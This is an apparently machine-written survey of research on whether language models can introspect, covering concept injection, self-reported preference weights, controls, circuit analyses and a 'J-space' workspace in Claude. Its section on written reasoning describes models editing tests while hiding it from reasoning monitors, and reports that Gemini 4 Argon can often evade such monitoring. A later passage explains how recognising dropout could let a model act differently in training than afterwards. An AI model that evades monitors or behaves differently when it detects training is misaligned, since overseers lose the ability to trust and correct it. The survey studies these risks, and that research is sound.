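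The questions also differed. "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, and a model can answer it well from text it has learned about grammar, without using its own probabilities. The work on language therefore shows that models do not automatically use those probabilities when they judge grammar, but it is weaker evidence about what they could report if asked about themselves.

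A later benchmark, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to respond in particular ways) and that this ability emerges from ordinary training. The ability did not transfer readily from one task or model to another.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Predicting a choice is different from explaining it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested explanations by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with a kind of decision to make, and assigned random weights between −100 and 100 to five attributes of the options. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. The character always chose the option with the higher score,

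score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each x is the normalised value of an attribute and w is its weight. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −40 for ceiling height and 80 for natural light, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with values of 1.0 and 0.2 scores −24, and one with 0.3 and 0.6 scores 36, so he takes the second. The models saw 50 such choices for each character and never saw the weights.

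Plunkett and colleagues used the models' later choices to estimate the weights they had learned, and separately asked the models to state those weights. The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the mini version. The original models, which had not seen the training choices, scored 0.10 and −0.01 when they described the same decisions, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. The models also could not have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because each question came in a separate conversation.

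Training the models on correct descriptions for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' descriptions of preferences that the researchers had not given them. In GPT-4o, the correlation for these preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

These reports are fairly accurate and do not depend on earlier outputs, but it is less clear whether they are grounded. Learning to choose low ceilings might have separately taught the model to describe itself as liking them, without the description drawing on the weights it uses to choose. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect. It would help to change those weights inside the model without retraining it, then check whether its self-description changes to match.

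### When the input already contains the answer

A report can also match a state because both depend on the input. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a test in which Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a model's activations. The model then received sentences with their group labels and had to label new ones. It did well, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations.

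Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the representation of the words before the model's first layer had processed them, and these did at least as well as the model. In another version, they shuffled the original moral labels before using them to define the groups, so that the groups still reflected activations but no longer followed meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the larger group. This removes the earlier evidence that the model has access to its activations, but it does not prove that the model lacks access, because an arbitrary grouping may simply be hard to learn from examples.

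The same problem affected a test of conflicting beliefs, in which a model knows that Paris is the capital of France but reads that the capital is Rome. Models had to predict the internal strength of each belief on a three-level scale, and were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 48% to 57%.

Changing a model's activations directly avoids this problem, because the input stays the same. But the model might detect only that something is odd, not that its activations were changed. To test for this, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but its activations were left alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which could tell altered runs from normal ones, often classified these prompts as internal interventions. When they were also given the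 option to answer that the text had manipulated them, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

An agent may be introspecting even if it cannot identify the source of a disturbance. A person can notice a strange thought without knowing where it came from, and Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could also fail to identify the source. But the gaslight condition shows that a correct "yes" in the simpler test is not necessarily a report about activations.

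### Information that never reaches the report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked whether anything had changed. A model that always says "yes" would catch every alteration, so the test included sham runs in which nothing had changed. One way to score it is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, F is the share of sham runs in which it does so, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With H at 70% and F at 30%, d′ is about 1.05. If the model says "yes" equally often in both, d′ is zero.

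Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the models' answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. The sample was large enough to show that any real advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points.

The information was nevertheless inside the models. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, a linear probe detected them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model trained to report such changes classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs correctly, so it was possible to pass the test. Part of the signal also reached Qwen2.5 7B's output. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence in that answer was lower when its activations had been altered (AUROC 0.647).

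Ferrara also planned comparisons with random disturbances that had an equal effect on the output, and with an observer who saw only the text. The matched disturbances worked as intended for only one model, and the observer was weak. These gaps would matter more if the models had succeeded, because both controls test whether a success has another explanation. The main limitation is the size of the models tested, since larger models have sometimes noticed changes of this kind.

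### A sense of internal position

An injected vector is an unusual event, and detecting it might not be useful to a model. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, proposes asking models about states that occur all the time. Proprioception is the sense, based on receptors in the muscles, by which a person knows where an arm is without looking. An observer can check the person's report by looking at the arm, but can't check a report about a thought in the same way.

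Geiping's main example is routing in a mixture-of-experts model, where a layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. A question might be "Which expert did layer 17 rank highest for the token 'cat'?" With 256 experts, a random guess is right once in 256 times. Routing is internal, because the model's text does not display it, and natural, because it happens at every token. Most earlier tests had only one of these properties:

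| Study | What the model reports | Internal? | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of its own answer | No | Yes |
| Plunkett and colleagues | The weights its choices reveal | No | Yes |
| Ferrara | A change to its activations | Yes | No |
| Geiping | Its routing and other internal values | Yes | Yes |

Geiping trained several models to answer such questions. Training changes a model's weights and therefore its routing, so an answer recorded earlier may no longer be true, and a model trained on outdated answers can only learn to guess them from the text. Geiping avoided this by taking each correct answer from the same run in which the model was learning to report it, and also gave less weight to questions that could be answered from the word alone. The models learned to report, among other things, their top expert and their strongest alternative to the word that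 followed, but not the top expert's share of the routing weight.

One of Geiping's requirements is that a natural change in the state should change the report even when the text stays the same. This can be tested when two experts are nearly tied, because rounding differences can make a model choose a different expert for the same word depending on whether it processes a text alone or in a batch. In these cases, the trained model named one of the two candidates but identified the one it had used no better than chance, so it may have learned to infer the likely routing from the text. However, the reports appear to be partly grounded in the actual routing, because when Geiping forced changes in it, reports from the models that had completed both stages of training followed those changes more often than chance. The exception was when a random expert replaced the top one.

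The new ability changed little else. The models claimed human attributes less often, but their honesty and truthfulness stayed broadly the same.

### Written reasoning as a self-report

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a self-report when read as an account of how the model reached its answer. It is also part of the process it describes, because each sentence becomes input for the next. The written reasoning can therefore influence the answer, but it can still leave out what mattered most. The model may also have chosen an action before it writes anything.

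One argument is that when a model cannot solve a hard problem without writing out its steps, the written text must contain the information it needs. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* cautions that this does not guarantee that people can understand the text, although models tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from it. The argument also does not cover a decision simple enough to make without writing, such as whether to cheat.

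Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Suppose a model has to repair a program and considers editing the test that checks it. If training penalises any mention of this shortcut in the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by repairing the program properly or by editing the test without writing about it. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone could not tell which it had learned.

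Google says in the safety report for its model Gemini 4 Argon that it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, or using their output as a training signal, so that the monitoring keeps working. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reads it as showing that Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a reason to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. One would expect this if hard tasks require the model to write down what it is doing.

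### Controls for a convincing test

The travel program's transcript shows whether it has searched for a seat, so any reader could report this correctly. To test whether the program introspects, a researcher would have to keep the transcript fixed, change the activations that represent the missing search, and ask the program about it before it writes anything that gives the answer away. The result would need several comparisons:

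| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Runs in which nothing has changed | The program always reports a problem |
| A classifier that sees only the input | The text contains the answer |
| A nearly identical model with the same evidence | Any similar model would give the same report |
| Other disturbances of equal effect, in the activations and in the prompt | The program detects only that something is unusual |
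| A probe, and a model trained to give the report | There was nothing to report, or the test could not register a correct report |
| A check on what training rewarded or penalised | The program has learned what to leave out |

A program could pass all of these and still not meet Lindsey's fourth criterion. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule can be reliable, and its output depends on the internal state, but like a smoke alarm, it doesn't represent that state as its own. To distinguish it from self-monitoring, researchers have to trace how the network produces the report.

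## Can language models notice a change made inside them?

Researchers can check a model's self-report more easily when they know what is happening inside the model, and one way to know is to put a concept there themselves. In concept injection, a researcher steers a model towards a chosen concept, such as "bread", and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. Lindsey introduced the method in October 2025, and researchers have since disagreed about what the models notice.

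### Injecting a concept

The method starts with a vector that represents the concept. Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its residual stream at the last token before the reply, when the model is about to write about bread. Subtracting the average recording for 100 other words removes what all such requests have in common:

v = a(bread) − average of a(w) over the 100 other words

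Lindsey then added this vector to the residual stream at one layer, multiplied by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model wrote its reply.

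Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as a hit only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and did not name the concept before reporting the thought. The last condition applies Lindsey's internality criterion by excluding cases where the model infers the injection from its own text. In one such case, with "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, said this was odd and changed its answer.

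Lindsey also ran trials without an injection, which serve the same purpose as Ferrara's sham runs. In 100 of these trials, Anthropic's publicly released Claude models never claimed to detect an injected thought. Some variants trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect one, which makes their correct detections much less informative.

### How often Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models tested, scored hits on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. With 50 trials per setting, 20% is about ten hits, and choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate the result slightly. VentureBeat quotes Lindsey as saying the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", since Claude had never encountered the task in training.

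The strength of the injection affected how the models failed. They usually didn't report weak injections, although the strength needed for them to notice varied by concept. Strong injections dominated the reply. With "dust" injected, Claude described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and at still higher strengths it often produced garbled text. Sometimes a model denied noticing a concept that still influenced its reply, as when Claude reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

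Claude noticed vectors for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" most often. It noticed no random vectors until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported only 9 out of 100. But it noticed reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, about as often as the originals at strength 4. The words it named for the reversed vectors, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern.

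### Telling a thought from a text

The injection might also make a model behave as if it had read the word "bread". To test this, Lindsey showed models an unrelated sentence and injected a concept only at the sentence's tokens. In separate prompts, Lindsey asked the model which word it thought about when it read the sentence and asked it to repeat the sentence exactly.

At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could often do both, and all nine models did well above chance, so the injected concept had not overwritten the text. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, because models are known to hold text and more abstract content in different forms, and attention can retrieve either. Opus did much worse when the prompt did not tell it to answer immediately. A model could also pass the first part because steering made it more likely to write "bread", so this test provides little evidence about whether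 the model noticed the injection.

### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. They counted how often the models reported an injection separately from how often they correctly named the injected concept, and left out incoherent replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
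|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection (best layer) | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the concept (best layer) | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Both models detected far more injections than they could identify. The most common wrong guess in both was "apple", and the others also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models detected an injection by reading its content, we would expect near misses, such as "violin" for "trumpets". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess.

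The wrong guesses are weaker evidence than they seem. The grading instructions counted any related word as correct, so near misses could hardly appear among the wrong answers. Better evidence comes from experiments that affected noticing a change and naming it to different degrees.

In one of these, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept, so that it appeared to have written "Bread" for no reason. At one layer, this raised the rate at which Qwen correctly named the concept from 6.1% to 23.8%. The rate of noticing injections rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer, and there were still no false alarms. In another, they stopped steering Qwen before it began its reply. It noticed about as many injections as before. It mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or late layers, but about as often as before when it was in the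 earlier layers they tested, so some of the concept's content can outlast the steering.

Qwen usually wrote its default guess, "apple", about 12 words into its reply. Correct names also came later, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, apparently because continued steering needed time to overcome the default.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on tests of 14 open models, found the same insensitivity to content with a different test. For example, it injected either "oceans" or a very different concept, such as "masquerades", into each model, then asked whether the model detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 moved significantly further towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

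Naming the concept correctly is therefore poor evidence of introspection, because steering alone can make the model say the word, as in Lindsey's "love" example. *Introspection or entropy?* calls this "concept leakage". Noticing the change is the better test, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work.

### Could steering simply produce a "yes"?

Steering might still make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Claude 20 unrelated questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Claude did not answer "yes" more often. Lederman and Mahowald found much the same, with a few exceptions. For example, Qwen, the model that kept guessing "apple", claimed a special interest in fruits on 22.7% of steered trials.

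This control can miss a real bias. Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no", and let g be its score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

If steering adds 3 to g for every question, its effect depends on where g started:

| | g before | P(yes) before | g after | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the Earth flat?" | −10 | 0.005% | −7 | 0.09% |
| "Do you detect a thought?" | −2 | 12% | 1 | 73% |

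Comparing the scores is safer than counting only the answers. The answers would show a large effect on the question about thoughts and none on the question about the Earth, although the push was the same for both.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. One strong injection raised g by 3.19 for the question about detecting a thought and by 3.22 for unrelated questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. In this small model, a general push towards "yes" explained all the apparent detection.

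*Introspection or entropy?* proposes that steering instead makes a model less certain of any answer, which moves g towards zero. This would weaken a firm "yes" as well as a firm "no". In several models, injection did push answers to obvious truths such as "Is the Earth round?" towards "no", which a simple bias towards "yes" cannot explain, though other models did not fit the pattern. On average, the question about detection shifted no more than the unrelated ones, but results for individual models ranged from +4.14 in one small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one. The tests did not include Claude. Growing uncertainty alone also cannot raise "yes" above 50%, because the two answers are equally likely when g reaches zero.

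Unrelated questions also differ from the main one in their framing, and a model may report strange things once a researcher has announced strange experiments. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the framing and changed the claim. At a setting where Qwen often reported injections, it also reported in 29% of coherent replies that it could feel its hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either, so framing could account for a good part of the effect but not all of it.

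They also asked steered models whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, the models claimed this as often as they claimed it about themselves, which suggests that those reports were not introspective. At some earlier layers, Qwen made the claim mostly about itself, but prompt length may explain the difference. The prompt about another model was longer, and a similarly long prompt about Qwen itself also produced few reports. The researchers therefore lost confidence in their initial view that the difference was evidence of Qwen's direct access to its own states.

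One way to keep steering from distorting the reply is to switch it off before the model answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did this, so the model could notice an injection only through what remained of it from earlier tokens. In one condition, Llama 3.3 70B distinguished runs with and without an injection with 75.2% accuracy. When the prompt also included a document supporting the idea that models can introspect, accuracy fell to 37.9%, mainly because the model reported an injection in 97% of the runs that had none. Switching off the steering removes one source of error, but how often the model reports an injection still depends heavily on the prompt.

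### Finding the disturbed sentence

A general bias towards answering "yes" would not help a model locate a disturbance. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. When they injected concepts into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They swapped the strengths within each pair, so favouring one position could not raise the model's score. Both abilities appeared only when the injection was in the first few layers, whereas Claude noticed injections best when they were made much later in the network.

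The same model had shown no real detection when it had to answer yes or no. A model that fails a yes-or-no question, as the smaller open models in Ferrara's study did, may therefore still have information that it can use when it has something to compare.

But the disturbed sentence might simply attract the model's answer, whatever the question. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested for this, and used disturbances with no meaning, so that no concept could leak into the reply. They altered the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of every layer at the tokens of one sentence. Dropout sets each number x to zero with probability p and enlarges the rest to compensate:

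x → 0 with probability p, otherwise x / (1 − p)

The average stays at x, because (1 − p) · x / (1 − p) = x. Gaussian noise instead adds a random number with mean zero, and its standard deviation σ sets the strength. Neither method pushes the activations in a consistent direction.

Eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters saw two sentences and had to choose the one whose processing had been disturbed. All reached at least about 80% accuracy at some strength of disturbance, and most reached 100%. The researchers then kept the disturbance but asked an easy question about content, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would be right only half the time. Every model had a range of strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer more than 95% of these questions correctly. In most models, the researchers also ruled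 out the possibility that the model was choosing the sentence with the less probable words.

When models had to judge a single sentence, each reported a disturbance at most 12.6% of the time if there was none. When the disturbances were strongest, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time. Under the same disturbances, no model answered "yes" more than 17.1% of the time to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French. A bias towards "yes" is therefore hard to accept as an explanation, and the rates for noise are far above the 50% that growing uncertainty could produce. Three models did less well. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was again much better at locating disturbances than at reporting them.

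Naming the kind of disturbance was much harder. Only two Qwen models became more accurate as both dropout and noise grew stronger. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards the answer "dropout", so it identified noise in 14.5% of cases even at full strength. When the options were changed to "masking" and "jitter", it matched noise to "jitter" up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. It is unclear why the words fit the disturbances, since the models' technical documentation doesn't mention either kind being used in training.

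Recognising dropout could matter for safety because some developers use it during training and switch it off afterwards. A model that recognised it could tell that it was in training, whatever text it was given. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that such a model would have a reason to behave well in training and differently later, but they did not test whether any model behaves this way.

### From artificial disturbances to ordinary states

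Claude never encountered injected concepts in training, so whatever detects them must have developed for another purpose. Lindsey suggests a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what is expected in the context. This fits the finding by Singh and colleagues that models often mistook "gaslight" prompts for injections. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result in the simpler test, but it also failed to distinguish these prompts from injections.

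A mechanism of this kind would not help the travel program, because its activations just before it cancels too early may be normal for a program that has not checked for a seat. The state matters because of what it is about, and it need not be unusual. The experiments show that information about a disturbance can affect what a model reports, but information about a missing seat check, low confidence or an intention might not affect the report in the same way.

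Models also seem to need a hint about what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. In a separate test, however, Claude appeared to use earlier activations without being asked to introspect. It was more likely to accept a word as one it had meant to write if that word had been injected.

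Later work looks more directly at ordinary content. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) starts from the difference between brain activity that people can describe, such as a deliberate plan, and the much larger part that they cannot. According to Laserson's *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?*, the researchers identified a part of Claude's activations called J-space. When asked about its thoughts, Claude usually reports the most prominent concept there. In one case that concept was "elephant", which Claude had reached without an injection. When the researchers replaced it with "lightning", Claude reported "lightning", which is good evidence that the report depended on the concept in J-space. The experiment did not test whether Claude could tell that "lightning" came from outside, but the travel program would not need that ability to report that it had not checked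 for a seat.

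## How do models produce reports of a change inside them, and can training improve them?

Researchers can inject a concept such as "bread" into a model by adding a vector to its activations, and the model sometimes answers that it detects an injected thought. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar and colleagues traced much of the path from the added vector to that answer in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts, one at a time, at layer 37. Gemma reported about 39% of the injections and never reported one when nothing had been injected.

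### How an injection turns "no" into "yes"

Gemma answers "no" by default, and much of the mechanism behind this is in the MLPs of its later layers. To see what these MLPs compute, the researchers used transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP but split its computation into many features. They called the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "no" gates. A typical gate is most active without an injection and becomes less active as an injection grows stronger, whether the injected vector points in one direction or the opposite one.

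One feature cannot produce this pattern alone, because its activity rises along only one direction. The gates depend on earlier features, which the researchers call evidence carriers. Each carrier becomes more active as an injection pushes in its preferred direction, and active carriers suppress the gates. A toy gate with two carriers shows the principle. Let x be the size of the disturbance along some direction:

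c₁ = max(0, x) and c₂ = max(0, −x)

If the gate's normal activity is 3 and both carriers subtract from it, then

gate = max(0, 3 − c₁ − c₂) = max(0, 3 − |x|)

Disturbances of 2 and −2 both lower the gate to 1. A similar mechanism may explain why Claude detected reversed concept vectors about as often as the originals. Gemma has hundreds of thousands of carriers. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is "granite", and others respond to generic features of text, such as interjections.

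Interventions support this account. Resetting the gates to their normal activity during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from an injected run into an ordinary one made Gemma report an injection up to 25.1% of the time, although there was none. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Resetting the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" made no meaningful difference, so an injection produces a "yes" mainly by switching off the "no".

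Naming the concept uses largely different parts of the network. To measure naming separately, the researchers began Gemma's reply for it with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let it name the concept. Resetting the gates lowered its success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Gemma detected injections best when they were in the middle layers, but it named the concept better the later the layer. This helps explain why models often notice an injection but name the wrong concept.

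The model's trained tendency to deny having thoughts also hides some accurate reports.

### What post-training adds

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, eliminated Gemma's false reports of injections without increasing its correct ones. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of the runs that had one and 42.3% of those that did not. Afterward, at the same injection strength, the rates were 39% and 0%. The gates' typical response was also much weaker before post-training.

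The developers of OLMo, another open model, publish its weights from each stage of training, so Macar and colleagues could look for the step that mattered. After OLMo had learned to imitate example answers, it still raised many false alarms. These almost disappeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then retrained the earlier version of OLMo in several ways and subtracted its false alarm rate from its detection rate:

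| Training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of answers | +14.4 |
| DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO on reversed pairs | −21.8 |

So the contrast between better and worse answers mattered more than the good answers themselves. The subject of the answer pairs mattered little, since training on any one subject produced some of the effect. Macar and colleagues do not explain why learning to prefer some answers to others helps a model detect injected vectors.

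### Deciding whether to report and which position to name

Macar and colleagues relied on transcoders, which only approximate a model, and on another model to grade the replies. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided both. They gave three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, a list of ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one token or at none. The model had to answer with that token's label or "none", and only the first token of its answer counted. On average, the models located 44% to 66% of the injections, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of runs without an injection.

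The researchers looked for the mechanism in attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that collect information from earlier positions. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model named any position. The researchers switched these heads off by replacing the heads' outputs in an injected run with outputs from an ordinary run. All three models then answered "none" more often, even when later heads still received information about the location. Switching gate heads on in an ordinary run led the models to name positions where nothing had changed. The researchers selected the heads for the two tests separately, and the two sets shared only about half their members, so "gate" describes an effect more than a fixed part of the network.

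One or two "router heads" in a single later layer helped determine which position the model named. Switching off a router head made the model less accurate at naming the position, while switching off most other heads had almost no effect. Router heads attend to the token just after the injected one. When the researchers redirected this attention to another position, that position became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

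In another test, the gate heads received outputs from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads received outputs from a run with an injection at another. The answers mostly followed the router heads:

| Model | Named the gate heads' position | Named the router heads' position | Named any one other position (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | 4.1% |
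| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | 2.0% |

Despite the shared name, gate heads pass on a signal that allows a report, while the gates in Gemma 27B hold one back. Both could belong to the same circuit, but the two studies used different tasks and models.

Zou and colleagues also asked why models locate some concepts better than others. An attention head scores each earlier position by multiplying that position's key vector k by the current position's query vector q. If an injection changes the key by Δk and the query stays the same, the score changes by

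Δscore = (Δk · q) / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. The result depends on how large Δk is and on how well it lines up with q. For concepts that the models located well, the main change in the keys was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for other concepts, but the query picked it up 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. Alignment therefore mattered more than size.

The models located only 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of random vectors of the same size. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to the content of the injection, not to just any disturbance. However, the comparison is uneven, because they chose the 300 concepts that worked best from a large vocabulary but did not select the random vectors this way. The models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested also reported meaningless noise. A safer conclusion is that models report a disturbance when it lines up with something their heads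 already read.

### Information that a model cannot yet report

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a model's activations contain with what the model can report at different points in its training. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed one at the first layer and asked the model which one they had disturbed. They also trained a probe to identify the disturbed sentence from the activations at the position where the model would answer. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

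| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time. In a separate test, also with random weights, a stronger disturbance left a trace that a probe could still detect 256 tokens after the list. Attention spreads such a trace even in an untrained network. A model that locates a disturbance may therefore have learned to use an easily available trace, without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

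The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model received none. The size of the gap also depends on the test. The released model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers disturbed layer 6 instead of the first layer.

This model had no post-training, yet it could report where a disturbance was. The result is consistent with the work on Gemma, because post-training taught Gemma to say "no" when nothing had happened, and choosing among nine sentences does not require that ability.

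### Reports that fade in the last layers

Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, found signs that a model can come close to reporting an injection and then deny it. Vogel injected a vector for "cat" into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.15% to 0.52%. When the prompt also explained how a transformer could access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.76% to 53%.

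Vogel then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier layer's residual stream, skipping the layers in between. "Yes" began to appear at about layer 46 of 64 and dropped sharply in the last two layers. *Latent Introspection*, a follow-up with nine concepts, found the same pattern. In injected runs, the probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layers 58 to 62, then fell greatly in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept had been injected also faded there. The follow-up found similar fading in two larger models.

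These results suggest that the last layers suppress accurate reports, but they may do so only as part of a general bias toward "no". In Vogel's tests, the last layers also made "yes" less likely when there had been no injection. The logit lens reads layers without changing them, so it cannot show that the model would have answered correctly if the last layers had behaved differently.

The prompt can overcome much of the suppression even when it contains no explanation. Qwen distinguished runs with an injection from runs without one with 84% accuracy when the follow-up was a vaguer question about whether any concept seemed especially salient, accompanied only by meaningless filler text.

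### A shared workspace inside Claude

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this assumption with a measurement. Their Jacobian lens, the method behind the J-space in Claude, measures how a small change at one layer affects the final layer:

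J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's output step gives a score for every word. Because of the averaging, a high score means the activation tends to make Claude say that word at some point, not necessarily next.

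The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Claude only counted, but the lens also showed "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the lens instead showed the word Claude was about to write.

In the global workspace theory of the brain, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many separate processes can read. The lens's connection with verbal reports is partly built in, because it is designed to find words that Claude might say, so evidence for a workspace has to come from other uses of the same content. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. They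 worked well for countries but poorly for numbers.

The network's middle-layer MLPs also amplify J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. According to Anthropic, J-space patterns in some parts of the network connect to about a hundred times as many components as ordinary patterns. A small set of attention heads passes J-space content from one position to another. Switching off these heads cut the rate at which Claude named an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

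But much of what Claude does bypasses the J-space. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them in about the right place without any number for the width appearing in the J-space. When asked how long the lines are, it brings the number into the J-space and reports it. In one case, changing that number altered the answer from 46 to 65, but the same change had no effect on where Claude broke the line. So a self-report can be accurate and depend on an internal state that does not control the behaviour being reported.

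The experiments with injected concepts are also better evidence about how Claude names a concept than about how it notices one, because the researchers started Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, and Claude only had to supply the concept. Noticing might not need the J-space. When a Spanish passage contained a French sentence, Claude still spotted the change of language after the researchers had replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. But that anomaly was in the text, and noticing one in the activations might work differently. The lens also covers only concepts whose names are single tokens.

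### Training models to report injections

Macar and colleagues improved Gemma's reports by training a single vector and adding it to the output of one MLP in every run, whether or not there was an injection. They trained the vector with 400 concepts, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and tested Gemma on 100 others. The detection rate rose by 75 percentage points, and the share of injections that Gemma both detected and named correctly rose by 55 points. There were still no false alarms.

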